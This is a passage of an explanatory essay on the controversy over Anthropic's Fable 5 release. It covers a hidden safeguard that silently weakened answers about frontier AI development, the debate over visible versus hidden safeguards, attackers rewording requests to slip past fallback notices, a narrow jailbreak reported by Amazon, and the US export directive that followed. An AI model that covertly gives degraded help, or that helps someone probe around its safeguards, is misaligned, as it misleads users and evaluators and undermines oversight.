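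Six teams are a small sample, and the 72.5 days is an estimate because no team did the exercise without the model. The task was defensive, but if Mythos 5 can make up for missing expertise in protecting a crop, it may do the same for someone designing a disease. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

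Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were broader than ideal and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. It promised to narrow them and to give a few vetted biology researchers a version without the biology limits.

### The silent safeguard

The launch post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. The safeguard covered requests about "frontier LLM development", which includes building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests instead of switching to Opus 4.8, but it would give less effective help, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

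Anthropic named three methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text of the request before the model processes it.
- **Steering vectors** alter the model's internal activity as it works out an answer.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, without retraining the rest.

Anthropic expected these methods to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. But if those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the model's responses to about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower that share.

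Critics noticed the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in "an under the table fashion" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The safeguard might have affected work like his, but AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also criticized it.

On June 10, the day after the launch, a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologized. Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible, and by June 11 it had rewritten the system card. Anthropic still restricts requests about frontier AI development, but they now fall back to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice.

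### Why hide it?

Anthropic's developer account on X, in a statement that Zvi reproduces, explained the original choice of silent safeguards by saying that attackers can probe visible ones. Attackers learn from each fallback notice that an attempt has failed, so they can reword the request until no notice appears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a technique for automating this search from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

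Attackers can learn from a visible safeguard by probing it, so it has to cover a wider range of requests and catches more innocent ones. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because it gives attackers no clear signal. Anthropic said it chose the hidden version so that it could release the model quickly with very few false alarms, and warned that the visible version would produce more.

This technical advantage doesn't show that hiding the safeguard was necessary. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a general way around Anthropic's visible cybersecurity safeguard and had not succeeded, although the UK institute had made progress. The LessWrong essay also asks why Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more dangerous, and Anthropic's statement did not answer this.

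One possible answer is that a hidden cybersecurity safeguard would endanger honest users. If Fable 5 reported no flaws in a hospital's software without actually searching it, the hospital might leave a serious one unfixed. But this is also a reason not to hide the limits on AI development, since a researcher can draw a false conclusion from a weakened answer.

Anthropic later said it was mainly concerned with foreign adversaries, whom terms of service and account bans do little to deter. In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that Chinese developers would soon learn to recognize the weakened answers, but ordinary users, with fewer resources, would not. Another reader doubted this, because a laboratory that had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with. Neither had test results, and Anthropic withdrew the safeguard before anyone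 could publish much evidence.

### The case for keeping competitors out

Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes access to the best model as a strategic asset, because developers use it to build the next one. The most obvious reason to withhold it from competitors is profit, but Anthropic said it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was.

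The research fellow Tom Davidson offered a fuller argument, which The AI Daily Brief's *Why Fable 5 Is The Most Controversial AI Release Ever* (2026) summarizes:

1. The greatest risks come from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.
2. To manage them, the leading laboratory must be able to pause during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI.
3. A pause is only workable if that laboratory has a decisive lead.
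4. No laboratory can keep such a lead if its competitors use its model for their own AI research.

Sharing the best model with competitors therefore greatly increases the danger. Davidson also gave a reason for secrecy, which is that competitors could probe a visible safeguard and find a way around it. He still opposed silently weakening the model's answers.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because laboratories could also agree to pause together, and then none would need a decisive lead. Anthropic itself had recently proposed that the industry slow down collectively, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Such an agreement would be hard to reach and enforce, so a lead might still be useful as a fallback.

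The argument also assumes that the leader would pause. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, predicted the opposite. He pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for frontier research while hindering others. "This means the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases," he wrote. A promise to pause under stated conditions that outsiders could check would answer much of Howard's objection. Without one, any leading company could use Davidson's argument to justify protecting its position.

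Anthropic judged in the system card that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's own researchers, especially senior ones. METR, an outside evaluator, thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Zvi saw a tension between this assessment and restricting competitors on safety grounds. The two can be consistent, because a model can speed up researchers long before it replaces them, and a company that waits until the danger is certain may already have lost its lead. But the evidence supports the restrictions more as a precaution than as an emergency measure.

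### Access, honesty and privacy

The public argument combined several complaints, and Anthropic's reversal answered only some of them.

| Objection | What it concerns | Did the visible safeguard answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists get a weaker model for ordinary questions | Access | No |
| Outside developers can't use Fable 5 to build frontier AI | Access | No, and it may stop more innocent requests |
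| One company decides who may use the best model | Access | No |
| Users can't tell when they receive a weakened answer | Honesty | Yes |
| Outside testers can't trust their results | Honesty | Mostly |
| Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days | Privacy | No |

The critics' objections differed. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert acknowledged that visible filters could frustrate users but considered them within Anthropic's power and consistent with its views. He criticized the hidden safeguard most strongly. Other critics also objected to the visible filters.

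### What users lost

People complained about the biology safeguard from the first day. The biomedical researcher Derya Unutmaz wrote, "I can't even say hello to Fable," and said the model responded only in incognito mode. Peter Gostev of Arena AI, who had helped test Anthropic's classifiers, recalled thinking during the testing that nobody would release a product that triggered so easily.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said the safeguards could hinder medical research. A cancer researcher using AI might lose help with the biology, and an Alzheimer's researcher might get worse help with the AI part of the work. Neyshabur thought that concentrating these abilities in one company would slow scientific progress and harm humanity overall. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a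 little too trigger-happy for launch".

These are individual reports, but Anthropic's own test results show that the cost varied greatly with the type of work. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve real software problems, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference. Terminal-Bench, which tests technical tasks on a computer's command line, gave a different result:

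| Model | Terminal-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

A safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on this test, and Opus 4.8 finished them. As a result, Fable 5 kept only about 30% of Mythos 5's advantage over the older model. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, many of whom never ask about anything sensitive, so it is a poor estimate for someone who does similar technical work all day.

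Zvi defended the visible restrictions by arguing that Anthropic was not going to give everyone Mythos 5, so without the safeguards people would have had Opus 4.8 all the time instead of about 5% of the time. This is a good reply to anyone who says Fable 5 left them worse off than before. It is less convincing to a biologist who gets the older model for nearly every question while competitors in the vetted program get the new one.

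The restrictions also gave some people a reason to switch to other models. The developer David Cramer wrote that he would not build on "a completely walled off ecosystem". Downloading an open-weight model avoids this problem because its maker can't weaken the downloaded copy later. If researchers who leave Fable 5 choose a Chinese open-weight model, a safeguard meant to slow foreign competitors could bring those competitors users. A few angry posts don't show how many people switched, and the most capable model remains attractive even with limits.

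Anthropic later reduced some of the restrictions. Its next model, Claude Opus 5, falls back less often on cybersecurity requests than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic also chose not to train that model on cybersecurity tasks. Leaving out a skill avoids blocking some harmless requests by mistake, since a company has less need to block what a model can't do well, but it also withholds the skill from honest users.

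The objection to private power would remain even if every classifier worked perfectly. A small group inside Anthropic decided that frontier AI development belonged on a list with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the people affected had no vote and little chance to object beforehand. They could switch to a competitor's model, an option people don't have when a government restricts something by law. That option becomes less useful as one company's lead grows, and Davidson's argument depends on a large lead.

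### What users could not know

Anthropic disclosed that it would weaken some answers but hid when it was doing so. The disclosure counts in its favor, since the company could have said nothing. But the disclosure was in a 319-page document, which few users would read. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users about fallbacks but didn't mention a safeguard that worked differently.

AI researcher Sayash Kapoor raised the problem that hidden safeguards can distort outside evaluations, according to The AI Daily Brief. If a hidden classifier wrongly flags a test, evaluators unknowingly measure a weakened model. They might report that Fable 5 is bad at a task, or that it is safe, when they have only seen the effects of the safeguard. Governments and customers rely on independent tests partly because they do not want to take a company's word for what its model can do.

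Hidden errors are also harder to correct. After the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report mistaken fallbacks, which they can see, but users can't report a weakened answer they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a company could therefore widen a hidden safeguard over time without outsiders noticing. The essay also describes conversations with friends working on AI safety, almost none of whom could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard. This made them reluctant to use Fable 5, so the safeguard may have slowed some of the work that Anthropic most wants to encourage.

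A hidden safeguard can make users suspicious of many more answers than it affects. Suppose 10% of the answers a researcher gets from a model are poor for ordinary reasons and a hidden safeguard weakens another 0.03%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 1,000 would be ordinary failures and 3 would be caused by the safeguard. The researcher cannot tell them apart and may reasonably suspect all 1,003. Zvi concluded that a visible safeguard would do less harm even if it triggered ten times as often.

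He also pointed out in Anthropic's defense that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects, and that users often can't see the effects in a particular answer. But limits from training are part of the model everyone uses, so outside testers can find them. Anthropic's hidden safeguard applied only to certain requests, so a tester and a researcher could use the same product and get different levels of effort without knowing it.

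### Where privacy comes in

Hiding the safeguard was mainly an honesty problem. Making it visible gave users more information about Anthropic's decisions but did not reduce the data Anthropic's systems had about users.

The privacy dispute was over the 30-day storage rule, which took effect the same day. The AI Daily Brief noted that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of that rule, which was a separate issue from the one that angered Lambert. The two disputes were easy to confuse because they concerned the same model in the same week.

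Unutmaz's complaint may involve both privacy and access. According to the newsletter, Fable 5 refused to respond because it identified the user as a biomedical researcher. If so, the safeguard reacted to stored information about the user as well as to the question. One user's experience can't establish how the classifier worked, but the explanation fits the report that incognito mode solved the problem.

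Under vetted access, as with other identity checks, a biologist who wants the unrestricted model has to give up some anonymity. A company can't easily offer both anonymity and unrestricted access if it believes the same answer could help a doctor or a weapon-maker.

### Dean Ball's warning

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was now at the Foundation for American Innovation, worried about the effect on safety policy. According to Goldman, Ball wrote that the hidden safeguard "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He welcomed the reversal but predicted that the resentment would have "a blast radius wider than Anthropic".

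According to Zvi, Ball thought that releasing such powerful models safely would require new kinds of intervention, including the 30-day rule, and considered the other Fable 5 restrictions crude but basically necessary. He was therefore warning that one badly chosen safeguard could discredit others he supported.

The timing made this more likely, because Amodei published a long essay on AI policy in the same week, and Bloomberg reported his view that the government should be able to block new models. Critics such as Conor Grogan read the essay as a plan for a cartel of the largest companies. David Sacks had made the same regulatory-capture argument the previous autumn, and critics could now point to a product in which Anthropic had hindered competitors in the name of safety.

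Ball also thought the episode was "reinvigorating the anti-SB-1047 coalition", the opponents of California's vetoed AI safety bill. That coalition had included prominent Democrats, so its return would not simply strengthen one party. The critics Goldman quoted were researchers, a former employee and Ball, and none held elected office. Their posts show that the safeguard angered people who follow AI closely, but not whether it changed any legislator's position. Anthropic had little time to win back trust before the government order of June 12, after which the company withdrew Fable 5 from everyone.

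## Restriction by the government and the party in power

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 was the first US government action to limit the release of a frontier model. It came from a president whose party had promised to remove federal obstacles to AI, so it helps test whether people judge a restriction by what it does or by who imposes it. A clean test would require two presidents to impose the same measure, but President Biden never ordered a company to withdraw a model. Anyone who claims that people changed their minds must therefore first rule out differences between the measures.

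### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 mainly asked developers for information. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had to make companies that were building the most powerful models report:

- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the work from attackers
- who held a model's weights, and how the company secured them
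- the results of safety tests, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or exploit software flaws

The rule covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at full capacity, would have taken about 12 days to perform 10^26 calculations.

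This reporting rule did not give officials the power to delay or block a model. The government got early access to models through separate, voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the federal standards agency, access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Fortune (2024) reported that Republicans saw Biden's AI orders as undermining innovation. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the "dangerous executive order" and to support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz read these words out approvingly on their podcast while explaining why they were backing Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reproduces much of that conversation.

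Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* reported that Andreessen described Biden's approach as a worse tyranny than 20th-century communists and fascists had imagined. SFist's *It's the Biden Administration's Fault That Big Tech Figures Embraced Trump* (2025) reported that he called his May 2024 meetings with Biden officials "absolutely horrifying" and summarized their position as "AI is going to be controlled by the government". His account of what the officials wanted goes far beyond what the order required, though someone who expected reporting to lead to licensing could have opposed the order for that reason.

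Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### Trump's order of June 2, 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the Trump administration began to plan its own reviews of new models. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives. Trump said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead, but he signed a revised version twelve days after the abandoned signing, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

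The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
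3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get it early.

An earlier outline allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text also states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license.

Officials contrasted the order with Biden's, saying that Biden had worked from the top down while Trump worked "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. This is partly fair, because Biden's reports were compulsory and Trump's reviews are not. But Trump's process gives officials the model itself, not just a report about it. It closely resembles the voluntary NIST agreements of the Biden years, though an intelligence agency now leads it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*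 (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but warned clients that it built a substantial structure for reviewing models before release.

The process also became less open. Biden published his computing threshold, so startups could work out whether the rule applied to them. Techdirt reported that the White House decided in August 2026 not to publish its new framework, leaving smaller companies unsure which models it covered.

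### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power. The main events were:

- **June 9:** Anthropic released Fable 5. It had told the government about the planned date several times and nobody had objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.
- **June 11:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.
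- **June 12, about 1 p.m.:** According to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.
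- **June 15:** Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials. By then more than 100 security experts had asked for a reversal, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*.
- **June 30:** The government lifted the restrictions, and the models returned on July 1.

The role of Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, is still unclear. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cited people familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy raised the problem during a call about something else and was worried about every company's frontier models. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios also reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, had called officials.

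CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. But export law treats giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered even a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, and a mistake could have brought criminal penalties.

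The three federal measures differ greatly in force:

| | Biden's order (October 2023) | Trump's order (June 2, 2026) | Commerce directive (June 12, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies to** | Models above a published computing threshold | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| **Government gets** | Reports and test results | Early access to the model | A veto over foreign users |
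| **Compulsory?** | Yes | No | Yes, with criminal and civil penalties |
| **Can stop a release?** | No | No | Yes, to foreign nationals |

### Two accounts of the risk and the refusal

Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguished universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in particular cases. The company said this jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

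Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Her opinion is useful outside evidence, although Anthropic chose to show her the report.

Officials told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that they felt they had "proof". Their concerns also went beyond a single bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic's side says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's warning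 may have prompted the directive without being its only cause.

A group with links to China was also suspected of having already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) traces this to Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials never raised the matter with it.

Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then acted reluctantly. One official described "begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic said it had no earlier warning of a national security threat, and that officials gave no details when they set the 90-minute deadline. The two sides also disagreed about why Amodei was hard to reach that morning.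 Officials said he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false".

Many of these claims are compatible. Amodei argued with officials on three calls, and the models stayed online until after the letter arrived, so Anthropic did decline to withdraw them voluntarily. Whether that was unreasonable depends partly on what "fix" meant. A company can usually block one known jailbreak, but many security experts say nobody can yet make a model immune to all of them. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. If so, Anthropic could have complied only by keeping the model offline.

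Anthropic also cited its 30-day storage rule in its defense. Customers had spent that week describing the same rule as an intrusion.

### Investors and officials

In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, published on June 15, Mike Masnick (2026), founder of the technology site Techdirt, accused Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley of a double standard. He wrote that some investors were defending Trump for doing what they had wrongly accused Biden of planning, while others were "conspicuously quiet". His articles are openly hostile to Trump, but the charge is specific enough to check against what people said.

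| Speaker | Earlier | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz**, investors | Backed Trump in 2024, partly because they feared federal control of AI | No public regret that Masnick could find |
| **David Sacks**, investor and presidential adviser | Accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" (October 2025) and reportedly raised concerns about the first draft order (May 2026) | Called the jailbreak "serious" and defended the directive |
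| **Donald Trump** | Ran on repealing Biden's order (2024) and rejected the first draft of his own (May 2026) | Signed the revised order, and his administration issued the directive |
| **Dean Ball**, former Trump AI adviser | Wrote that federal policy was heading somewhere worse than under Biden (spring 2026) | Called the directive "simply cartoonish" |

Andreessen and Horowitz have a better defense than Masnick allows. In 2024 Horowitz was open to later regulation. He compared early AI rules to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour, but added, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." By 2026 something that needed regulation had arguably started happening. In an investigation that Techdirt republished, ProPublica reviewed a Microsoft presentation from May showing that Mythos had found 90 "critical" flaws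 in a single Microsoft product in April alone. No model available in 2024 had shown a comparable ability.

Horowitz's principle could therefore justify supporting some restriction, but it does not explain the two men's silence about this one. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI, so it had little commercial reason to defend Anthropic. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 as well, and Masnick still found no complaint from either man. Their silence is weak evidence of approval, since investors may stay quiet to avoid a quarrel with a sitting president.

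Another investor at the firm, Martin Casado, did react, quoting Sacks's account of Amodei's refusal and writing, "This is crazy. What are we even doing here?" It is unclear whether he meant the government's order or Anthropic's refusal.

Techdirt quotes an interview in which the investor Jason Calacanis explained why his peers had been so angry at Biden but tolerated Trump's tariffs: "Because Biden didn't return their calls." On this view, investors judge a government by their access to it, whichever party is in power. Calacanis said he was describing other people's thinking, not his own, and he was talking mainly about trade. Still, his explanation fits the 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz complained at length about meetings they could not get.

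Sacks's position is easier to defend than it first looks, because ordering one car off the road after a report of faulty brakes is different from inspecting every car before sale. He could support the first and oppose the second, as he did in August when he compared a federal AI agency to a DMV. He also did not run the response. He had left his White House job earlier in the year, and his ally Sriram Krishnan was about to leave too. The administration's policy changed partly because different people were making it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the growing role of officials such as Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles, who took the danger to banks seriously.

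But the directive grew beyond a one-time recall. An administration official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Ball called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. This system is closer to Sacks's DMV than to a recall, and arguably worse than a DMV, which publishes its rules.

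The administration did not formally break the promise it had made ten days earlier. Trump's order states only that its section on frontier models does not authorize licensing, and Lutnick relied on export law instead. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress did not write those export powers with publicly available AI services in mind.

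Trump had also created a program in July 2025 to sell American AI to allies. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that this program conflicted with a directive that barred every foreign customer. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quoted a similar complaint from Ball on X. Ball could not understand why an administration willing to export advanced chips to China wanted to keep Britain from using the best models.

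Ball also could not tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic in particular. They had been fighting the company for months over a Pentagon contract, though Sacks denied any connection. The later request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute, counts against pure retaliation. However, Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

There is thus evidence of a double standard, though not everyone held one. The administration became interested in reviewing models because the threat had grown and the decision-makers had changed, but neither change explains why people who had feared government control of AI accepted an order with no published standard. Ball, who had worked for Trump, applied the same standard to both presidents and criticized his own side more harshly.

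### Representative Beyer's answer

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticized both of Trump's measures. JURIST reported his objections to the June 2 order. After the shutdown, the local news site ARLnow asked him whether the directive was justified and proportionate. In *Beyer calls Trump administration's approach to AI 'haphazard' after advanced models pulled* (2026), he called the administration's overall approach "haphazard" and "deeply concerning" but did not address the specifics of the order against Anthropic.

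Beyer may have had good reasons to criticize the president without taking a position on the restriction, although a skeptic could say he was judging the measure by who imposed it. If he had not seen the NSA's evidence, he could not be expected to say whether the model was dangerous. It is also consistent to want strong rules and to object when officials improvise them in an afternoon.

Beyer's answer is one case, and it shows caution more clearly than a reversal. No Democrat had to defend a similar shutdown under Biden, so Democrats have no earlier position on record to contradict. To tell these explanations apart, a reporter could ask Beyer what he would have wanted a Democratic president to do with the same warning from Amazon.

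### Anthropic's own position

Anthropic had asked for a government power to block dangerous models, then objected when the government blocked Anthropic's own, and critics mocked the company for it. Masnick wrote, "Be careful what you ask for, Dario." The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, said a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, also thought Anthropic bore some responsibility. He noted that the company had recently called for a pause in AI development and suggested the White House might now have imposed one.

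In its June 12 statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government issued the directive without a law written for the purpose, and by Anthropic's account the letter gave no details of the danger. If so, the directive failed to meet at least the standard of transparency. Anthropic's position is similar to supporting the police's power to search homes while objecting to a search without a warrant.

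Amodei had publicly supported a blocking power earlier the same week, so Anthropic did not invent that support after the fact. It is harder to know whether the company would accept a fair process that went against it. Its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong financial reason to find fault with this process. Anthropic had also warned in April that the effects of Mythos on national security "could be severe", yet in June it asked officials to trust that a bypass of the safeguards was minor. Both statements can be true, but a nervous official could reasonably have given more weight to the first.

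Zvi, the newsletter writer who had defended Anthropic's visible safeguards, took a position that fits neither side's interests. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he argued that the White House needs the power to take a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency. He also thought Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when officials asked. But after learning what Amazon had found, he concluded that there was no real jailbreak. Few others that month judged the power, the company's response and the evidence separately, as he did.

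### Telephone surveillance under Bush and Obama

Surveys about an older dispute, over NSA surveillance, show how much the party in power can matter to ordinary voters. Pollsters asked Americans about newly revealed NSA surveillance in January 2006, under the Republican George W. Bush, and in June 2013, under the Democrat Barack Obama. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) compared the answers. Overall approval barely changed, from 51% to 56%, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to approve under Bush and less likely under Obama.

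Pollsters asked about different kinds of surveillance in 2006 and 2013. In 2006, they asked about the NSA "secretly listening in on telephone calls and reading e-mails" of terrorism suspects "without first getting court approval". In 2013, they asked about the agency getting "secret court orders" to track the calls of millions of Americans. The Bush program was therefore more intrusive for each person and lacked court approval, while the Obama program covered far more people.

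A Democrat who cares about courts and a Republican who dislikes mass collection could both have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to who was president. But Pew Research Center's full release, *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013), contains a better comparison. Pollsters asked nearly the same question in July 2002 and June 2013: whether the government should be able to monitor everyone's email and online activity if officials said this might prevent attacks.

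| | Phone program acceptable, 2006 (Bush) | Phone program acceptable, 2013 (Obama) | Allow email monitoring, 2002 (Bush) | Allow email monitoring, 2013 (Obama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Republicans** | 75% | 52% | 53% | 45% |
| **Democrats** | 37% | 64% | 41% | 53% |
| **Independents** | 44% | 53% | 45% | 38% |

With similar wording, the swings shrink by more than half. Republican support for email monitoring fell by 8 points instead of 23, and Democratic support rose by 12 instead of 27. Differences between the two phone programs may therefore explain much of the larger swings. Independents' support for email monitoring also fell, by 7 points, so Republicans may have followed a general decline as memories of September 11 faded. Only Democrats became more supportive. However, the 2013 email question was asked of only 165 Republicans and 238 Democrats, with margins of error of about 9 and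 8 points.

A second survey in June 2013 suggests that wording affects the level of support more than it affects the gap between parties. Pew Research Center (2013) asked whether people approved of the government collecting phone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts", and 45% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats did. Both figures are lower than for the question that mentioned court orders, but the gap is 13 points, compared with 12 on the earlier question.

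The parallel makes it plausible that many voters would accept the same AI restriction more readily from their own party's president, but it cannot show that this happened in June 2026. The pollsters interviewed different people in each survey, so some of the change may come from voters switching parties rather than changing their opinions. The policies also differed, since the NSA programs were government surveillance justified as fighting terrorism, while the directive controlled who could use a commercial product. And the surveys measured public opinion, whereas the reactions to the directive came from investors, officials, a legislator and the company itself, most of whom had a financial or political stake. An experiment could avoid these problems by describing the same order to two randomly assigned groups of voters, attributing it to Biden for one group and to Trump for the other.

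## Refusing surveillance work: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The NSA's telephone programs were government surveillance, and Anthropic refuses to let its models do some work of that kind. In the resulting dispute with the Pentagon, the company defended the restriction as protecting privacy, while critics objected that a private supplier was overruling elected officials.

### The usage policy of September 2025

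*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors who worked with federal law enforcement agencies and wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of American citizens. Two senior Trump administration officials said anonymously that the refusals had deepened hostility to the company. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Some contractors had no good substitute because Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

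Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes the policy, which banned customers from using Claude to track a person's location, emotional state or communication "without their consent", or to find content to censor for a government. House Republicans had spent much of the previous year attacking AI tools for government censorship, so they also opposed the second use.

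OpenAI's policy banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". The two phrases sound alike, but they differ in whose agreement counts. Anthropic's wording requires the consent of the person under surveillance, while OpenAI's seems to require only that someone with authority approves. Four hypothetical cases show the difference:

| Task | Anthropic: no tracking "without their consent" | OpenAI: no "unauthorized monitoring" |
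|---|---|---|
| Police with a warrant follow a suspect's phone | Banned, because the suspect has not agreed | Probably allowed, because a judge has |
| An agency buys location records from a data broker | Banned | Unclear, since no law may forbid it but no judge has approved it |
| An officer secretly looks up a former partner | Banned | Banned |
| Rescuers find a hiker who chose to share a location | Allowed | Allowed |

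Suspects rarely consent to surveillance. Anthropic's wording, read literally, therefore rules out nearly all police tracking, including tracking that a court has approved.

The officials complained that the policy was vague and that Anthropic might be enforcing it according to its politics. The first complaint was fair. Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement, so a contractor bidding for a job could not be sure what Claude would be allowed to do. The second complaint has much less support. Albergotti described the policy as long-standing and gave no example of Anthropic approving similar work for another agency or an earlier president, which would have been good evidence of bias. Anthropic declined his request for comment.

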